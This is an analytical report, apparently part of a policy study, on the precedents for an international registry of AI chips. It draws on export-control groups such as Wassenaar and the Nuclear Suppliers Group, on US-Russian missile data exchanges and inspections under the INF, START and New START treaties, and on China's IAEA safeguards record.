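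Estimates of Chinese output vary widely. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026, and up to 1.6 million dies across the whole Ascend range. A die is a single piece of processed silicon, and a 910C contains two, so there are more dies than finished chips. The 910C has roughly 0.8 times the rated speed of an H100, so meeting Huawei's 910C target would add about 480,000 H100-equivalents in a year. That is somewhat less than Epoch AI's central estimate of all the compute smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Shortages of advanced memory could hold production below both Kessler's estimate and Huawei's plan.

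The controls are only one cause of this growth. Beijing was pursuing self-sufficiency in chips before 2022, and it discouraged purchases of the H20 and H200 even when Washington allowed their sale. Looser controls alone would probably not have stopped Huawei's expansion. Still, the controls guaranteed Huawei customers who could no longer buy the best American chips, and the talk of tracking gave Beijing a security argument for rejecting the less advanced ones.

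Signal-delay checks could in principle cover Ascend chips too. But they are only as reliable as the manufacturer's control of the chips' secret keys, because a company that kept copies could make one chip respond in place of another. Washington would therefore have to trust Huawei's keys, and Beijing would have to trust Nvidia's.

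## How exporting states share information with one another

A government that refuses to sell a sensitive machine achieves little if the buyer can get the same one from another country. Since the early Cold War, exporting states have therefore told one another about sensitive sales and the buyers they turn away. Some have shared this information for decades with governments they distrusted. But nearly all of it concerns countries outside the group, which included China for most of that time.

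### From CoCom to Wassenaar

Members of CoCom, the Cold War export-control committee, could veto one another's sensitive sales to the Soviet bloc and China, so each learned of such sales in advance. According to the House Select Committee, CoCom kept three control lists, covering atomic energy, munitions, and dual-use industrial goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The group had 17 members by the time it was dissolved.

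CoCom closed in March 1994. Russia, formerly its main target, joined the talks on a successor 18 months later and became a founding member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which began work in 1996. Its control list was close to CoCom's last one, but members could no longer veto one another's exports. Wassenaar has no written list of target countries, but an American official told the House committee that members had verbally agreed to target Iran, Iraq, North Korea and Libya.

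The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated as nuclear suppliers even while CoCom was trying to keep Western technology from the Soviets. In 1975, a year after India tested a nuclear device, the two rivals met in London with Britain, Canada, France, Japan and West Germany to agree conditions for nuclear exports. They could work together because neither wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons. These seven countries' meetings grew into the Nuclear Suppliers Group. *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), published by the IAEA, the UN-linked agency that inspects civilian nuclear sites, contains the group's own account of its history.

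The Nuclear Suppliers Group issued guidelines in 1978 and was then inactive until 1991. Britain had known since 1976 that Pakistan was buying dual-use goods that no export controls covered. Without a forum for discussing such purchases, suppliers took several years to arrange controls.

SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, counts four such groups today. The table compares them with CoCom.

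| Group | Goods | What members tell one another | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom, 1949–1994 | Strategic goods of all kinds | Planned sales that need approval | Target | Target |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group, 1975 | Nuclear and related dual-use goods | Refusals, with consultation before another member sells | Member since 2004 | Member |
| Australia Group, 1985 | Goods useful for chemical and biological weapons | Refusals and suspicious purchases | Outside | Outside |
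| Missile Technology Control Regime, 1987 | Missiles, large drones and their parts | Refusals and suspicious purchases | Applied in 2004, not admitted | Member |
| Wassenaar Arrangement, 1996 | Conventional arms and dual-use goods, including computers | Refusals and half-yearly totals of some sales | Outside | Member |

None of the four multilateral export control regimes can compel a member to act. Their rules bind members politically but not legally, and each government applies them through its own export laws, as Brockmann and Héau explain in *The multilateral export control regimes*.

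### How one refusal reaches the other members

Suppose that on 1 March France refuses to let a company sell 20 hydrophones to a survey firm in a country outside the Wassenaar Arrangement. Hydrophones are underwater microphones, and the best can help track submarines, so assume that these are on Wassenaar's Sensitive List. The Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015) require France to tell all the other members by 30 April, and preferably by 31 March.

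The French notice gives the item's number on the control list, a short description and the quantity. It also gives the names and addresses of the survey firm and any agent, the firm's stated use for the hydrophones, and France's reason for refusing. For less sensitive goods, France would report refusals only in a twice-yearly summary, which would give the destination country but not the buyer.

In November the survey firm tries to buy from a German supplier. Germany is free to approve the sale, because the French notice does not oblige anyone else to refuse. But the French refusal is less than three years old and the transaction is essentially the same, so Germany must tell every member about its approval within 60 days, by which time the hydrophones may already have shipped.

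The Nuclear Suppliers Group has a stricter rule. Since 1992, a member that wants to approve a dual-use sale that another member has refused must consult that member first. If France had refused a sale that Germany wanted to approve, France could argue against the sale but not block it, because the group does not decide on licences collectively. The United States maintains the computer system that members use to share information.

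Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement report completed sales in much less detail than refusals. For Sensitive List goods, they report twice a year how many units they licensed or shipped to each country outside the group, without naming the buyers. The refusal notices help members spot suspicious buyers, but a registry would need a full entry for every chip sold.

Governments have to collect new information even to produce these totals, because some sensitive goods can be exported without an individual licence. An American rule of January 1998 required exporters to report such shipments of Sensitive List goods to non-members every six months. The Bureau of Export Administration set a 1 August deadline for reporting shipments made from January to June.

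Refusals also cover only a small part of the trade. The European Commission counted 487 in the European Union in 2024, compared with 18,549 individual licences and many more shipments under general permissions. Even if every state that exports AI chips shared all its refusals, the others would still know little about where most chips had gone.

Wassenaar members treat the information they share as confidential diplomatic correspondence, and the group has no inspectors to check it. The Nuclear Suppliers Group gets some help from the IAEA, because its members export specialised nuclear equipment to countries without nuclear weapons only if those countries accept IAEA inspections of all their nuclear activities. No comparable agency inspects data centres.

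### Why China is in one group and not the others

China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in May 2004 with American support. The Arms Control Association's *Does China Belong in the Missile Technology Control Regime?* notes that Washington found China's membership easier to support partly because China was already an acknowledged nuclear power. China could also supply countries that other members had turned away, so those members had a reason to want it bound by the same guidelines.

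John Wolf, the State Department official responsible for non-proliferation, told Congress that joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group would encourage China to play a more responsible role, according to USINFO's *State Dept. Recommends Broader Nonproliferation Role for China* (2004). The Arms Control Association reported at the time that he cited China's "broad cessation" of nuclear relations with Iran and its seven years of cooperation in a smaller committee of nuclear exporters. But China had also agreed to supply a reactor to Pakistan, contrary to the group's guidelines. The deal could go ahead because the group does not hold new members responsible for deals they completed before joining.

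China applied to join the Missile Technology Control Regime in July 2004. Its record on missile exports, which Wolf conceded was less than desirable, counted against it. In September the United States and China were arguing over American sanctions, which a Chinese spokesman called "wrong practices". In October the regime's members failed to agree on China's application. The Arms Control Association reported that they also failed to reach consensus on ten other applicants, including Romania and Slovenia.

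A year later in Madrid, members decided not to take up the Chinese application. In interviews reproduced by China Digital Times, American and British officials said this was because they still doubted that China was keeping its promise to apply equivalent controls. According to SIPRI, China also applied to the Australia Group and Wassenaar in the 2000s. Those applications stalled too, and China gradually lost interest.

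Wassenaar's rules also give members that want to restrict China's access to advanced technology a reason not to admit it, even if its own export controls were excellent. Members notify one another of export refusals only when the destination is outside the group. If China joined, the Netherlands would no longer have to notify other members when it refused to sell chip-making equipment to a Chinese company, and Beijing would start to receive the names of suspect buyers elsewhere. China could also veto additions to the control list.

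China has objected to these groups for other reasons. Brockmann and Héau report that it has argued at the United Nations that the groups unduly restrict developing countries' access to technology for peaceful purposes. China has called for a different approach to trade controls, and several developing countries have joined the criticism. The Nuclear Suppliers Group acknowledges that outsiders have complained about its secrecy and about rules they did not help to write. It replies that its members have refused listed goods to only a few of the countries in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons.

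China has not rejected the groups entirely. In its white paper on arms control, published at the end of 2025, it highlights its active part in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. As a member, it is entitled to see other members' notices, including American ones, and is supposed to issue its own. The United States and China have therefore shared a channel for sensitive trade information for more than 20 years, though outsiders cannot see how much either contributes. Sharing is easier because a notice about a buyer in a third country reveals little about either government's own nuclear forces. It may reveal some of what a government's intelligence services know, which is a reason to keep the explanation of a refusal short.

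### Russia's veto and the move to smaller groups

Wassenaar adds items to its control list only by consensus, so any one member can block a proposal. The United States used this power in the 1990s, when it alone opposed doubling the speed at which computers needed a licence. Russia has used it much more broadly since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. SIPRI reports that Russia has blocked new items in Wassenaar, the missile regime and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and that Wassenaar has failed to adopt several major proposals.

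Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement still agreed on changes to its lists in December 2025, according to its *Control Lists*. Officials have also continued to discuss semiconductors and quantum computers within the group, and governments have then adopted the controls individually. In September 2025, for example, the European Commission added advanced computing circuits and equipment for making and testing chips to the EU's own list after Russia had kept them off Wassenaar's, as WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025) reports.

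The most important chip controls did not depend on Wassenaar. The United States imposed its October 2022 rules alone. In early 2023 the Netherlands and Japan agreed with Washington to restrict exports of advanced chip-making equipment, though the three governments did not publish the terms. Because these three countries make most of the equipment that China cannot easily replace, they could do more together than Wassenaar's 42 members had managed by consensus. Working as a small group also lets them avoid showing draft controls to Russia, which is a Wassenaar member.

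Relations among the allies have become less reliable since then. In March 2025 the US Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings and sharply reduced staff contact with foreign governments. Under the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, the United States would work with partner countries to extend its restrictions to the chip-making equipment they export. Some American observers doubt this can succeed unless the US government starts negotiating with those countries again.

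### What China learns from its rare-earth licences

Governments also learn about foreign companies by requiring export licences for goods those companies cannot easily get elsewhere. China refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets, lasers and electronics. Since April 2025, exporters have needed a Chinese licence for each sale of seven of them, including dysprosium and terbium, which go into powerful magnets for electric cars, wind turbines and missiles.

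China's Ministry of Commerce wants to know who will use the material and for what before it judges an application. In June 2025 the Financial Times reported that the ministry was asking Western companies for production details and confidential customer lists, and that companies feared for their trade secrets. Magnet buyers who withheld the information risked a halt in production. SIPRI concludes that the controls have given China a far more detailed picture of which companies, including European ones, depend on its products.

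Washington has gathered similar facts about Chinese buyers through licence applications and end-use checks. Each government has collected commercial information about the other's companies without offering any about its own. If Beijing says that a registry would expose Chinese industry, American and European manufacturers can point to the forms they have had to submit to China's Ministry of Commerce.

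China tried to extend its rare-earth controls in October 2025. The new rules added five elements and, for the first time, covered goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths. They called for case-by-case decisions on materials for advanced chips and for AI research with potential military uses. If Beijing had enforced them fully, companies in the chip supply chain might have had to tell it about their production and customers.

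After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, Beijing suspended the October rules for a year. On 9 November 2026, a day before the suspension was due to end, Beijing extended it to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. The licences introduced in April 2025 are still compulsory, as Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes, so buyers of the seven elements they cover must keep supplying information.

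Later in November, China also extended its suspension of a ban on sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, this time to 27 January. In VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, said that the general licensing requirements remained, as did the prohibition on sales to American military users. The truce has made some minerals easier to buy, but the demands for information continue.

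### A registry among allies

The countries that make AI chips and chipmaking equipment could build a registry from methods that suppliers' groups already use. They could agree on common descriptions of the chips, warn one another about buyers they have refused and report their exports. They would need to add serial numbers and buyers' names to these reports, which Wassenaar's sales reports leave out. Some current proposals begin with such a registry among allies.

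The Wassenaar Arrangement would be poorly suited to hosting the registry. Russia could block the necessary changes, and Taiwan, where TSMC is based, is not a member. A separate agreement among the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would cover most of the supply chain with far fewer governments. It could start without China's consent, but it would not cover Huawei's Ascend chips.

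Beijing would have little reason to trust a record that its rivals compiled to watch Chinese buyers, and no way to check the entries. If the allies followed Wassenaar's practice of reporting only sales to outsiders, the record would also leave out the chips in American data centres, which worry Beijing most.

A smaller exchange, modeled on the Nuclear Suppliers Group, might be possible sooner. Washington and Beijing could warn each other about attempts by third parties, such as terrorist groups, to obtain large numbers of AI chips. Neither would have to reveal its own stock. But such warnings would not show whether either government was keeping to a limit on its own AI development. For that, each would have to declare its chips and let the other check them.

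## Nuclear data exchanges between Washington and Moscow

For most of the years between 1988 and 2023, Washington and Moscow exchanged lists of the nuclear missiles they had built to destroy each other and let the other side's inspectors check them. The lists gave each missile's type and location and, under the last treaty, an identifying number, which is the kind of detail a chip registry would need. The two governments took about three decades to become this open.

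### Counting from outside

In the late 1950s, American officials did not know how many missiles the Soviet Union had. In early 1960, US intelligence forecast that the Soviets would have 140 to 200 intercontinental missiles ready to launch by mid-1961. By September 1961, spy satellites had photographed many of the likely bases, and analysts put the number at 10 to 25. John F. Kennedy had won the presidency after warning of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor, but the United States was ahead.

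Satellites made the first agreements possible. In 1972, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) led to a freeze on the number of missile launchers on each side. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that the Soviet Union refused inspections because it feared espionage. The two sides therefore agreed to check the freeze only by "national technical means", a state's own satellites and other remote sensors, and promised not to interfere with each other's. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated a later treaty for the United States, recalled that this promise was still among the easiest points to settle.

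The SALT negotiators worked from American figures for Soviet forces. In the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversations*, Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, explains the arithmetic behind a ceiling of 62 Soviet missile submarines. He starts with the "41–43 which we think you have" and adds older boats that the Soviet Union could replace to reach 48. Submarines it could build in exchange for old land-based missiles bring the total to 62. He tells the Soviet side that Washington does not mind how Moscow arrived at the same number.

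Moscow hid such details even from its own diplomats. In a transcript from the National Security Archive (a research group in Washington), a former Soviet diplomat recalls asking Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko why the negotiators couldn't visit an airfield or factory to see the bombers they were discussing. That was impossible because the aircraft were top secret. The diplomat knew one of them only by its American name, Backfire, and used that in his telegrams home.

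The two sides first agreed on a common set of figures in 1979, as part of the SALT II treaty. The Soviet Union declared 1,398 launchers for intercontinental missiles, 950 launchers on submarines and 156 heavy bombers. The United States declared 1,054, 656 and 573. By one account, the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semyonov, told his American counterpart that disclosing the Soviet figures had undone 400 years of Russian history, but that perhaps this was no bad thing. The figures were national totals without locations, and the United States never ratified the treaty.

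### From totals to an itemised list

| Agreement | What each side declared | How the other side checked |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | No agreed list of forces | Satellites and other remote sensors |
| SALT II, 1979, never ratified | A national total for each category of weapon | Satellites and other remote sensors |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, by type and site | Satellites, inspections, and monitors outside a missile plant in each country |
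| START I, 1991 | Long-range missiles, launchers and bombers, by type and site, with identifiers for mobile missiles | Satellites, many types of inspection, and monitors outside missile plants |
| New START, 2010 | The same, with an identifier for every missile and bomber and the number of warheads on each deployed missile | Satellites and up to 18 inspections a year in each country |

The breakthrough came with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, under which the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles. American reluctance to open private premises predates the AI industry, and it helped limit the treaty's inspections. Washington had demanded the right to inspect any suspicious site, but when Moscow showed in 1987 that it might agree, American intelligence agencies and defence companies objected to Soviet visitors, and Washington settled for inspections of listed sites.

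The treaty left the Soviet Union free to build the SS-25, a longer-range missile whose first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20. To make sure no SS-20s left the plant at Votkinsk, up to 30 American monitors lived beside it. They watched the fence and gates and could measure or X-ray anything leaving that was big enough to hold a banned missile, but they never went inside. Soviet monitors did the same at a private company's plant in Magna, Utah.

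START I extended inspections to long-range missiles, which mattered much more to both countries' security. New START limited each country to 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and to 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. It also dropped the monitors at the factory gates. Baker reports that they were expensive and not very useful, but according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*, the United States tried to restore them at Votkinsk and Russia refused.

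Detailed lists are harder to fake than totals. Baker points out that if Russia had declared only its total number of missiles, the United States would have needed to know about many Russian bases to disprove it. Once Russia declared a number for every base, a visit to one base could expose a lie. For the same reason, a chip registry with an entry for each data centre would be much easier to check than a national total such as the one China now publishes.

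### One missile from factory to scrapyard

A hypothetical Russian mobile missile, built at Votkinsk in 2015 with the identifier 1207, would have left the following trail of records under New START.

1. Russia notifies the United States 48 hours before the missile leaves the plant, so that American satellites can watch for it.
2. When the missile reaches its base, Russia sends another notice. The notices pass between two offices called Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in each capital, which are staffed day and night.
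3. Every six months the two countries exchange a full set of data. Missile 1207 appears in it by number, type and base.
4. An American inspection team announces its visit at least 32 hours before it lands in Russia. It names the base only after arriving, and Russia must then halt movements of missiles there within an hour.
5. The Russian hosts say how many warheads each missile at the base carries. The inspectors choose missile 1207. Technicians open its front end and put soft covers over the warheads, and the inspectors count the covered shapes.
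6. When Russia retires the missile, it destroys it, reports this and leaves the remains where satellites can see them.

Before New START, Washington and Moscow assumed a fixed number of warheads for each type of missile. In 2011 they began to exchange the actual numbers, the Arms Control Association reported.

The treaty allowed each country ten visits a year to bases with deployed weapons and eight to sites that held only undeployed ones, such as storage depots. Random selection made even ten visits effective. If Russia had put extra warheads on 10% of its missiles and inspectors had checked one missile at random on each of the ten visits, they would have had a 65% chance of catching at least one of these missiles within a year (1 − 0.9^10) and an 88% chance within two.

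Both countries used all 18 visits in the first year and exchanged about 1,800 notices, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. They paid close attention to reciprocity. Gottemoeller told reporters in 2012 that if the Russians announced an inspection, the Americans would announce one about a day later. By the time inspections stopped in 2020, the two sides had carried out 328, close to the maximum for nine years. They had exchanged more than 25,000 notices by early 2023.

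### What stayed hidden

The lists left out much of each arsenal. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) gives expert estimates of roughly 4,000 warheads for each country, with about 1,700 deployed on long-range missiles and bombers. New START did not limit warheads in storage or short-range nuclear weapons. It also slightly undercounted deployed warheads, because it counted each bomber as carrying one warhead, however many it could carry.

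The two governments published totals from their data exchanges but kept the full exchanges confidential. The Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START* lists the totals Russia declared for March 2022, which were 526 deployed missiles and bombers and 1,474 warheads. A shared chip registry could follow the same practice, which would hide a company's entries from its competitors but not from the rival government.

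To protect secrets, hosts also escorted the inspectors everywhere and examined their equipment. In START I, the two governments reserved the right to suspend almost all the checks during a crisis, so that they could scatter their missiles to protect them from attack. They expected to use this right rarely. A similar clause for AI chips would be dangerous, because a government could complete a forbidden training run during the suspension.

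New START's inspectors could use a radiation detector to confirm that a covered object was *not* nuclear. Confirming that an object is a warhead is much harder, because the radiation that identifies the plutonium also reveals something about the weapon's design. In September 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative to find a way for the IAEA to monitor plutonium from dismantled weapons without learning how the weapons worked.

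Their answer was the information barrier. A detector measures the radiation from a sealed container, and a shielded computer asks whether plutonium is present, whether its mix of isotopes is typical of weapons, and whether there is more than an agreed amount. It then shows only a green or red light and keeps the measurements to itself. (An impostor object with enough weapons-grade plutonium would also get a green light, so the device cannot prove that something is a real warhead.)

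Both the host and the inspectors must trust such a device. The host worries that it will leak secrets, while the inspectors worry that the host has rigged it to show a passing result. One remedy is to build several identical devices and let the inspectors choose one at random for the measurement and another to take apart. By the time the Trilateral Initiative ended in 2002, engineers had demonstrated prototypes and lawyers had drafted a model agreement, but neither government ever submitted plutonium for checking under it. Both countries had new presidents by then, and neither president pushed the work forward.

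Researchers have since proposed cryptographic counterparts for AI chips. The nuclear record suggests caution about relying on them too early, because Washington and Moscow protected their secrets for decades with soft covers and escorts while the sophisticated device was still confined to laboratory work.

### How the exchange collapsed

New START's inspections ended almost six years before the treaty did. The two governments paused them in March 2020 because of COVID-19. When Washington tried to resume them in August 2022, six months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Moscow refused, saying that its inspectors did not have equal access to American sites. Moscow then postponed a meeting of the commission that dealt with such disputes, and in January 2023 the United States declared that Russia was violating the treaty.

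President Putin suspended Russia's participation the following month. He said Russia could not let Americans inspect its nuclear sites while Washington and its allies openly sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine (Los Angeles Times, *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends*, 2026). Russia stopped sending notices under the treaty on 28 February. The United States responded by refusing to host Russian inspectors (U.S. State Department, 2023), and it also withheld its own notices and half-yearly data. Both countries said they would still respect the limits, but neither could fully verify that the other was doing so.

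New START remained in force after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and the two sides were still exchanging notices a year into the full-scale war in Ukraine. Data exchange can evidently continue between governments very hostile to each other, but it is much less likely to last once one of them is arming the other's enemy in a major war.

The measures that revealed the most ended first. Inspections stopped in 2020, notices and data exchanges in 2023, and the limits on nuclear forces in February 2026. But the State Department was still notifying Russia of long-range missile launches in 2023, under a separate 1988 agreement. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (November 2026) reported that the two countries continued to carry out a range of Cold War measures for reducing nuclear risks. Advance notice of a missile test reveals very little about where the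 other missiles are, and both sides benefit if nobody mistakes the test for an attack.

The two governments still disputed what belonged on the list. In 2018 Moscow complained that Washington had met the limits only by leaving out 56 submarine launchers and 41 B-52H bombers that Washington described as converted. These made up most of an alleged excess of 101, according to *The New START Treaty* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. Because the dispute was about particular pieces of equipment and whether their conversions were genuine, experts could examine the claims. No shared list existed during the missile-gap debate of the 1950s.

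New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year if Washington did the same, but President Trump did not accept. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, said an extension would not have helped the United States, because the treaty left out Russia's short-range weapons and all of China's. In Abu Dhabi that week, American and Russian negotiators discussed new talks. Axios reported that they had considered an informal six-month arrangement, but the Kremlin insisted that any extension must be formal (Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026)).

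No new treaty has followed. In late September the Kremlin called talks long overdue. On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they set no date and accepted no limits, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said he saw no grounds for expecting formal arms control talks with the United States, with or without China, Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026) reported. A week later, Putin's adviser Yuri Ushakov said that no three-way consultations on nuclear risks were planned yet (Bashinform's *Ушаков* (2026)).

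### Why the two sides could afford openness

Each government could use the lists to choose targets, but this was tolerable because it did not let either side win a nuclear war. An attacker that destroyed every missile silo would still face missiles from submarines at sea, whose positions were not in the database. In terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, better monitoring added little to what either side could gain by breaking the deal and attacking.

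Rough parity also helped, because neither side was so far behind that an honest list would have exposed it as weak. According to another National Security Archive transcript, the Americans feared the Soviet advantage in numbers, particularly of heavy missiles, while the Soviets feared the better quality of American weapons. Each side also gained a limit on the other's forces in return for its information.

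Conditions are less favourable for exchanging data on AI chips than on nuclear weapons. China has only a small fraction of the computing power that the United States has, and no agreement limits either country's stock, so neither would secure a limit on its rival by disclosing its own chips. Data centres also cannot be hidden at sea, as missile submarines can. The two countries' nuclear weapons would discourage an open missile attack on a data centre, but they offer much less protection against hackers or sanctions.

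### From missiles to chips

Baker's 2023 study makes the most detailed case that the nuclear experience applies to AI. Baker did most of the work as a contractor for OpenAI, but the views are Baker's own. Baker considers agreements on AI training that uses many specialised chips, verified through inspections and on-chip mechanisms, and finds that most of the likely obstacles resemble ones that governments overcame in nuclear agreements. Governments disclosed the positions of missile bases, which are at least as sensitive as data centres, and let inspectors work close to secret warheads and uranium centrifuges. Baker estimates that inspecting chips in data centres would, very roughly, cost no more than the nuclear inspections that states already accept. The IAEA spent about $150 million on its checks in 2022.

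This optimism depends on engineers developing affordable ways to check what chips are doing without exposing the owner's data, and on governments starting with a limited system that they could strengthen later. The strongest nuclear inspection systems all started small and expanded. Inspectors counted medium-range missiles before they counted long-range ones, and the IAEA began with research reactors before it covered other nuclear sites.

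Baker finds no known major failure in the checks under the INF, START I or New START treaties. The record is encouraging but hard to interpret, because neither side is known to have attempted the worst violation, a large hidden force above the limits. In the one serious allegation of secret cheating, the United States said a Russian missile broke the INF Treaty. It made the accusation 26 years after the treaty took effect and more than a decade after inspections had ended, probably relying mostly on satellites and other intelligence.

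Nuclear treaties may also be an unusually favourable example. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention lets members request inspections of suspicious sites, but none ever has. Baker acknowledges that AI has so far been a lower priority for governments than nuclear weapons, so they are less likely to accept costly checks.

The most obvious difference is scale. New START limited the two countries to 1,600 launchers and bombers between them, while the world had roughly 20 million AI chips at the end of 2025. If each chip moved three times on its way to a data centre, a registry would receive 60 million notices, compared with 25,000 under New START. Computers could easily handle that volume, but catching a small but dangerous diversion would be harder. A cluster of 10,000 chips would be only 0.05% of the stock. If an owner removed that many registered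 chips, inspectors who checked for 150 registered chips at random would have about a 7% chance of finding one missing. They would need to check for about 6,000 to have a 95% chance.

Washington and Moscow relied mainly on satellites to find undeclared missiles. Satellites miss small chip clusters, so a registry would have to rely more on monitoring chip factories. This should be easier than monitoring the production of nuclear goods, because fewer companies are involved. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield notes that each of the controlled dual-use nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies.

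Later proposals borrow directly from the missile treaties. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would move nearly all AI chips into declared, monitored facilities. They expect large sites to be easy to confirm because intelligence agencies probably know where they are, and would leave smaller ones mainly to national governments. Scher and Thiergart would apply START's factory-gate monitoring to data centres, checking for chips going in or out. They think this could start within two years, using fences and cameras that are often already in place. A chip is much easier to smuggle through a gate than a missile, but the thousands needed for a large cluster would be harder to hide.

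Inspectors can also infer a missile's purpose from its shape, which they cannot do with an AI chip. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) objects that arms control relies on physical measurements that experts can confirm independently, and that no comparable test can show in advance whether an AI system will cause harm. This is a strong objection to a treaty on how AI systems behave, but a much weaker one to a list of chips, since inspectors can count chips and read their serial numbers.

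Private ownership is a serious obstacle in the United States. An American company hosted Soviet monitors at its plant in Utah, but it was a military contractor whose main customer was the US government. Cloud companies have thousands of customers, many of which have their own secrets.

The nuclear exchange has also always been between two countries with arsenals of similar size. China has declined to join them, arguing that its arsenal is far smaller.

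## China's record in arms and nuclear declarations

China has not joined the exchanges of missile data between Washington and Moscow, but since the 1980s it has reported other sensitive facts to international bodies, including its arms sales, its civilian plutonium and the nuclear material at a few of its sites. It has stopped some of these reports, and it has broken off contact with American weapons scientists and arms negotiators. Its reasons matter for a compute registry, because revealing less might stop a government from leaving over how much it had to disclose, but not from leaving over American arms sales to Taiwan.

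### How the IAEA accounts for nuclear material

The most elaborate system of nuclear declarations that China has joined belongs to the IAEA, which calls its checks "safeguards". Inspectors use them to confirm that nobody has diverted uranium or plutonium from civilian use to make a bomb. The method resembles a bank audit. The operator divides a plant into areas, measures everything that enters and leaves each one, and periodically measures the stock on hand. Any shortfall is "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

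MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and finds 588 kg at the end, so its MUF is 12 kg. To judge how serious that is, inspectors compare it with the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* gives the agency's values as 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium.

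The missing 12 kg would therefore be enough for a bomb. But if the plant's measurements are uncertain by 1% of the year's receipts, or 80 kg, the missing plutonium may never have existed. A thief could also take 8 kg without causing a noticeable shortfall, so the IAEA adds seals and cameras and reports each MUF figure with its limits of accuracy. Chips come in whole numbers, so a chip count would not have this measurement problem.

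China's safeguards agreement with the IAEA, *Accord du 20 septembre 1988 entre la République populaire de Chine* (1989), contains detailed secrecy rules. The IAEA may request only the minimum information it needs, may not pass what it learns to any other state, and must restrict access to staff who need the information. It can publish summary figures only if both its board and China agree. China can require IAEA staff to read its most sensitive design documents in China. It can also reject individual inspectors, although repeated refusals that obstruct inspections are referred to the board.

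### The sites China opens

Countries without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty must put all their civilian nuclear material under safeguards. The treaty exempts the five nuclear powers it recognises (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China). Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament project, explains that all five have volunteered some civilian sites for safeguards to ease complaints that the treaty is discriminatory.

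China was the last of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states to agree to international inspections of some of its nuclear plants. It joined the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1984 and surprised delegates at the agency's conference the following year by offering to open some of its plants, according to the Los Angeles Times article *China, in Surprise Move, to Open Some Atomic Plants for Inspection*. China and the IAEA signed the agreement in September 1988, and it took effect on 18 September 1989. China did not join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty until March 1992.

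Under the agreement, China gives the IAEA a list of civilian sites and the agency chooses which to inspect. China may add or delete sites, and it may withdraw material from an inspected site if it notifies the agency. Inspectors are therefore looking only for unannounced withdrawals. For 2024, the agency concluded only that material in "selected facilities" in the five countries had stayed in peaceful use or had left safeguards as the agreements allow, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

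In 2019, IAEA safeguards applied to three Chinese facilities: one of the country's dozens of power reactors, a research reactor and an enrichment plant. According to Hiroshima for Peace, the IAEA does not publish how many inspections it carries out in the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

China also signed an Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that widens what a country reports and where inspectors may go. According to the IAEA, China signed it on 31 December 1998 and it took effect on 28 March 2002, earlier than for any of the other four powers. But each of the five negotiated its own version. China's deals mainly with its nuclear trade and cooperation with countries that have no nuclear weapons, so it helps the IAEA monitor those countries more than it helps the agency monitor China.

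An agency for AI that copied these arrangements would have full access to countries with few AI chips, but in the United States and China it would see only what each government chose to show, which would do very little to reassure either government about the other.

Still, joining the system improved China's own records. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) reports that American laboratories began training Chinese specialists in nuclear accounting in 1984. By July 1994, five of them had completed long stays at Los Alamos or Brookhaven. The specialists set up accounting programmes, starting with China's two nuclear power plants, Qinshan and Daya Bay. Such records help a government track its own nuclear material even if it never shares them with other countries.

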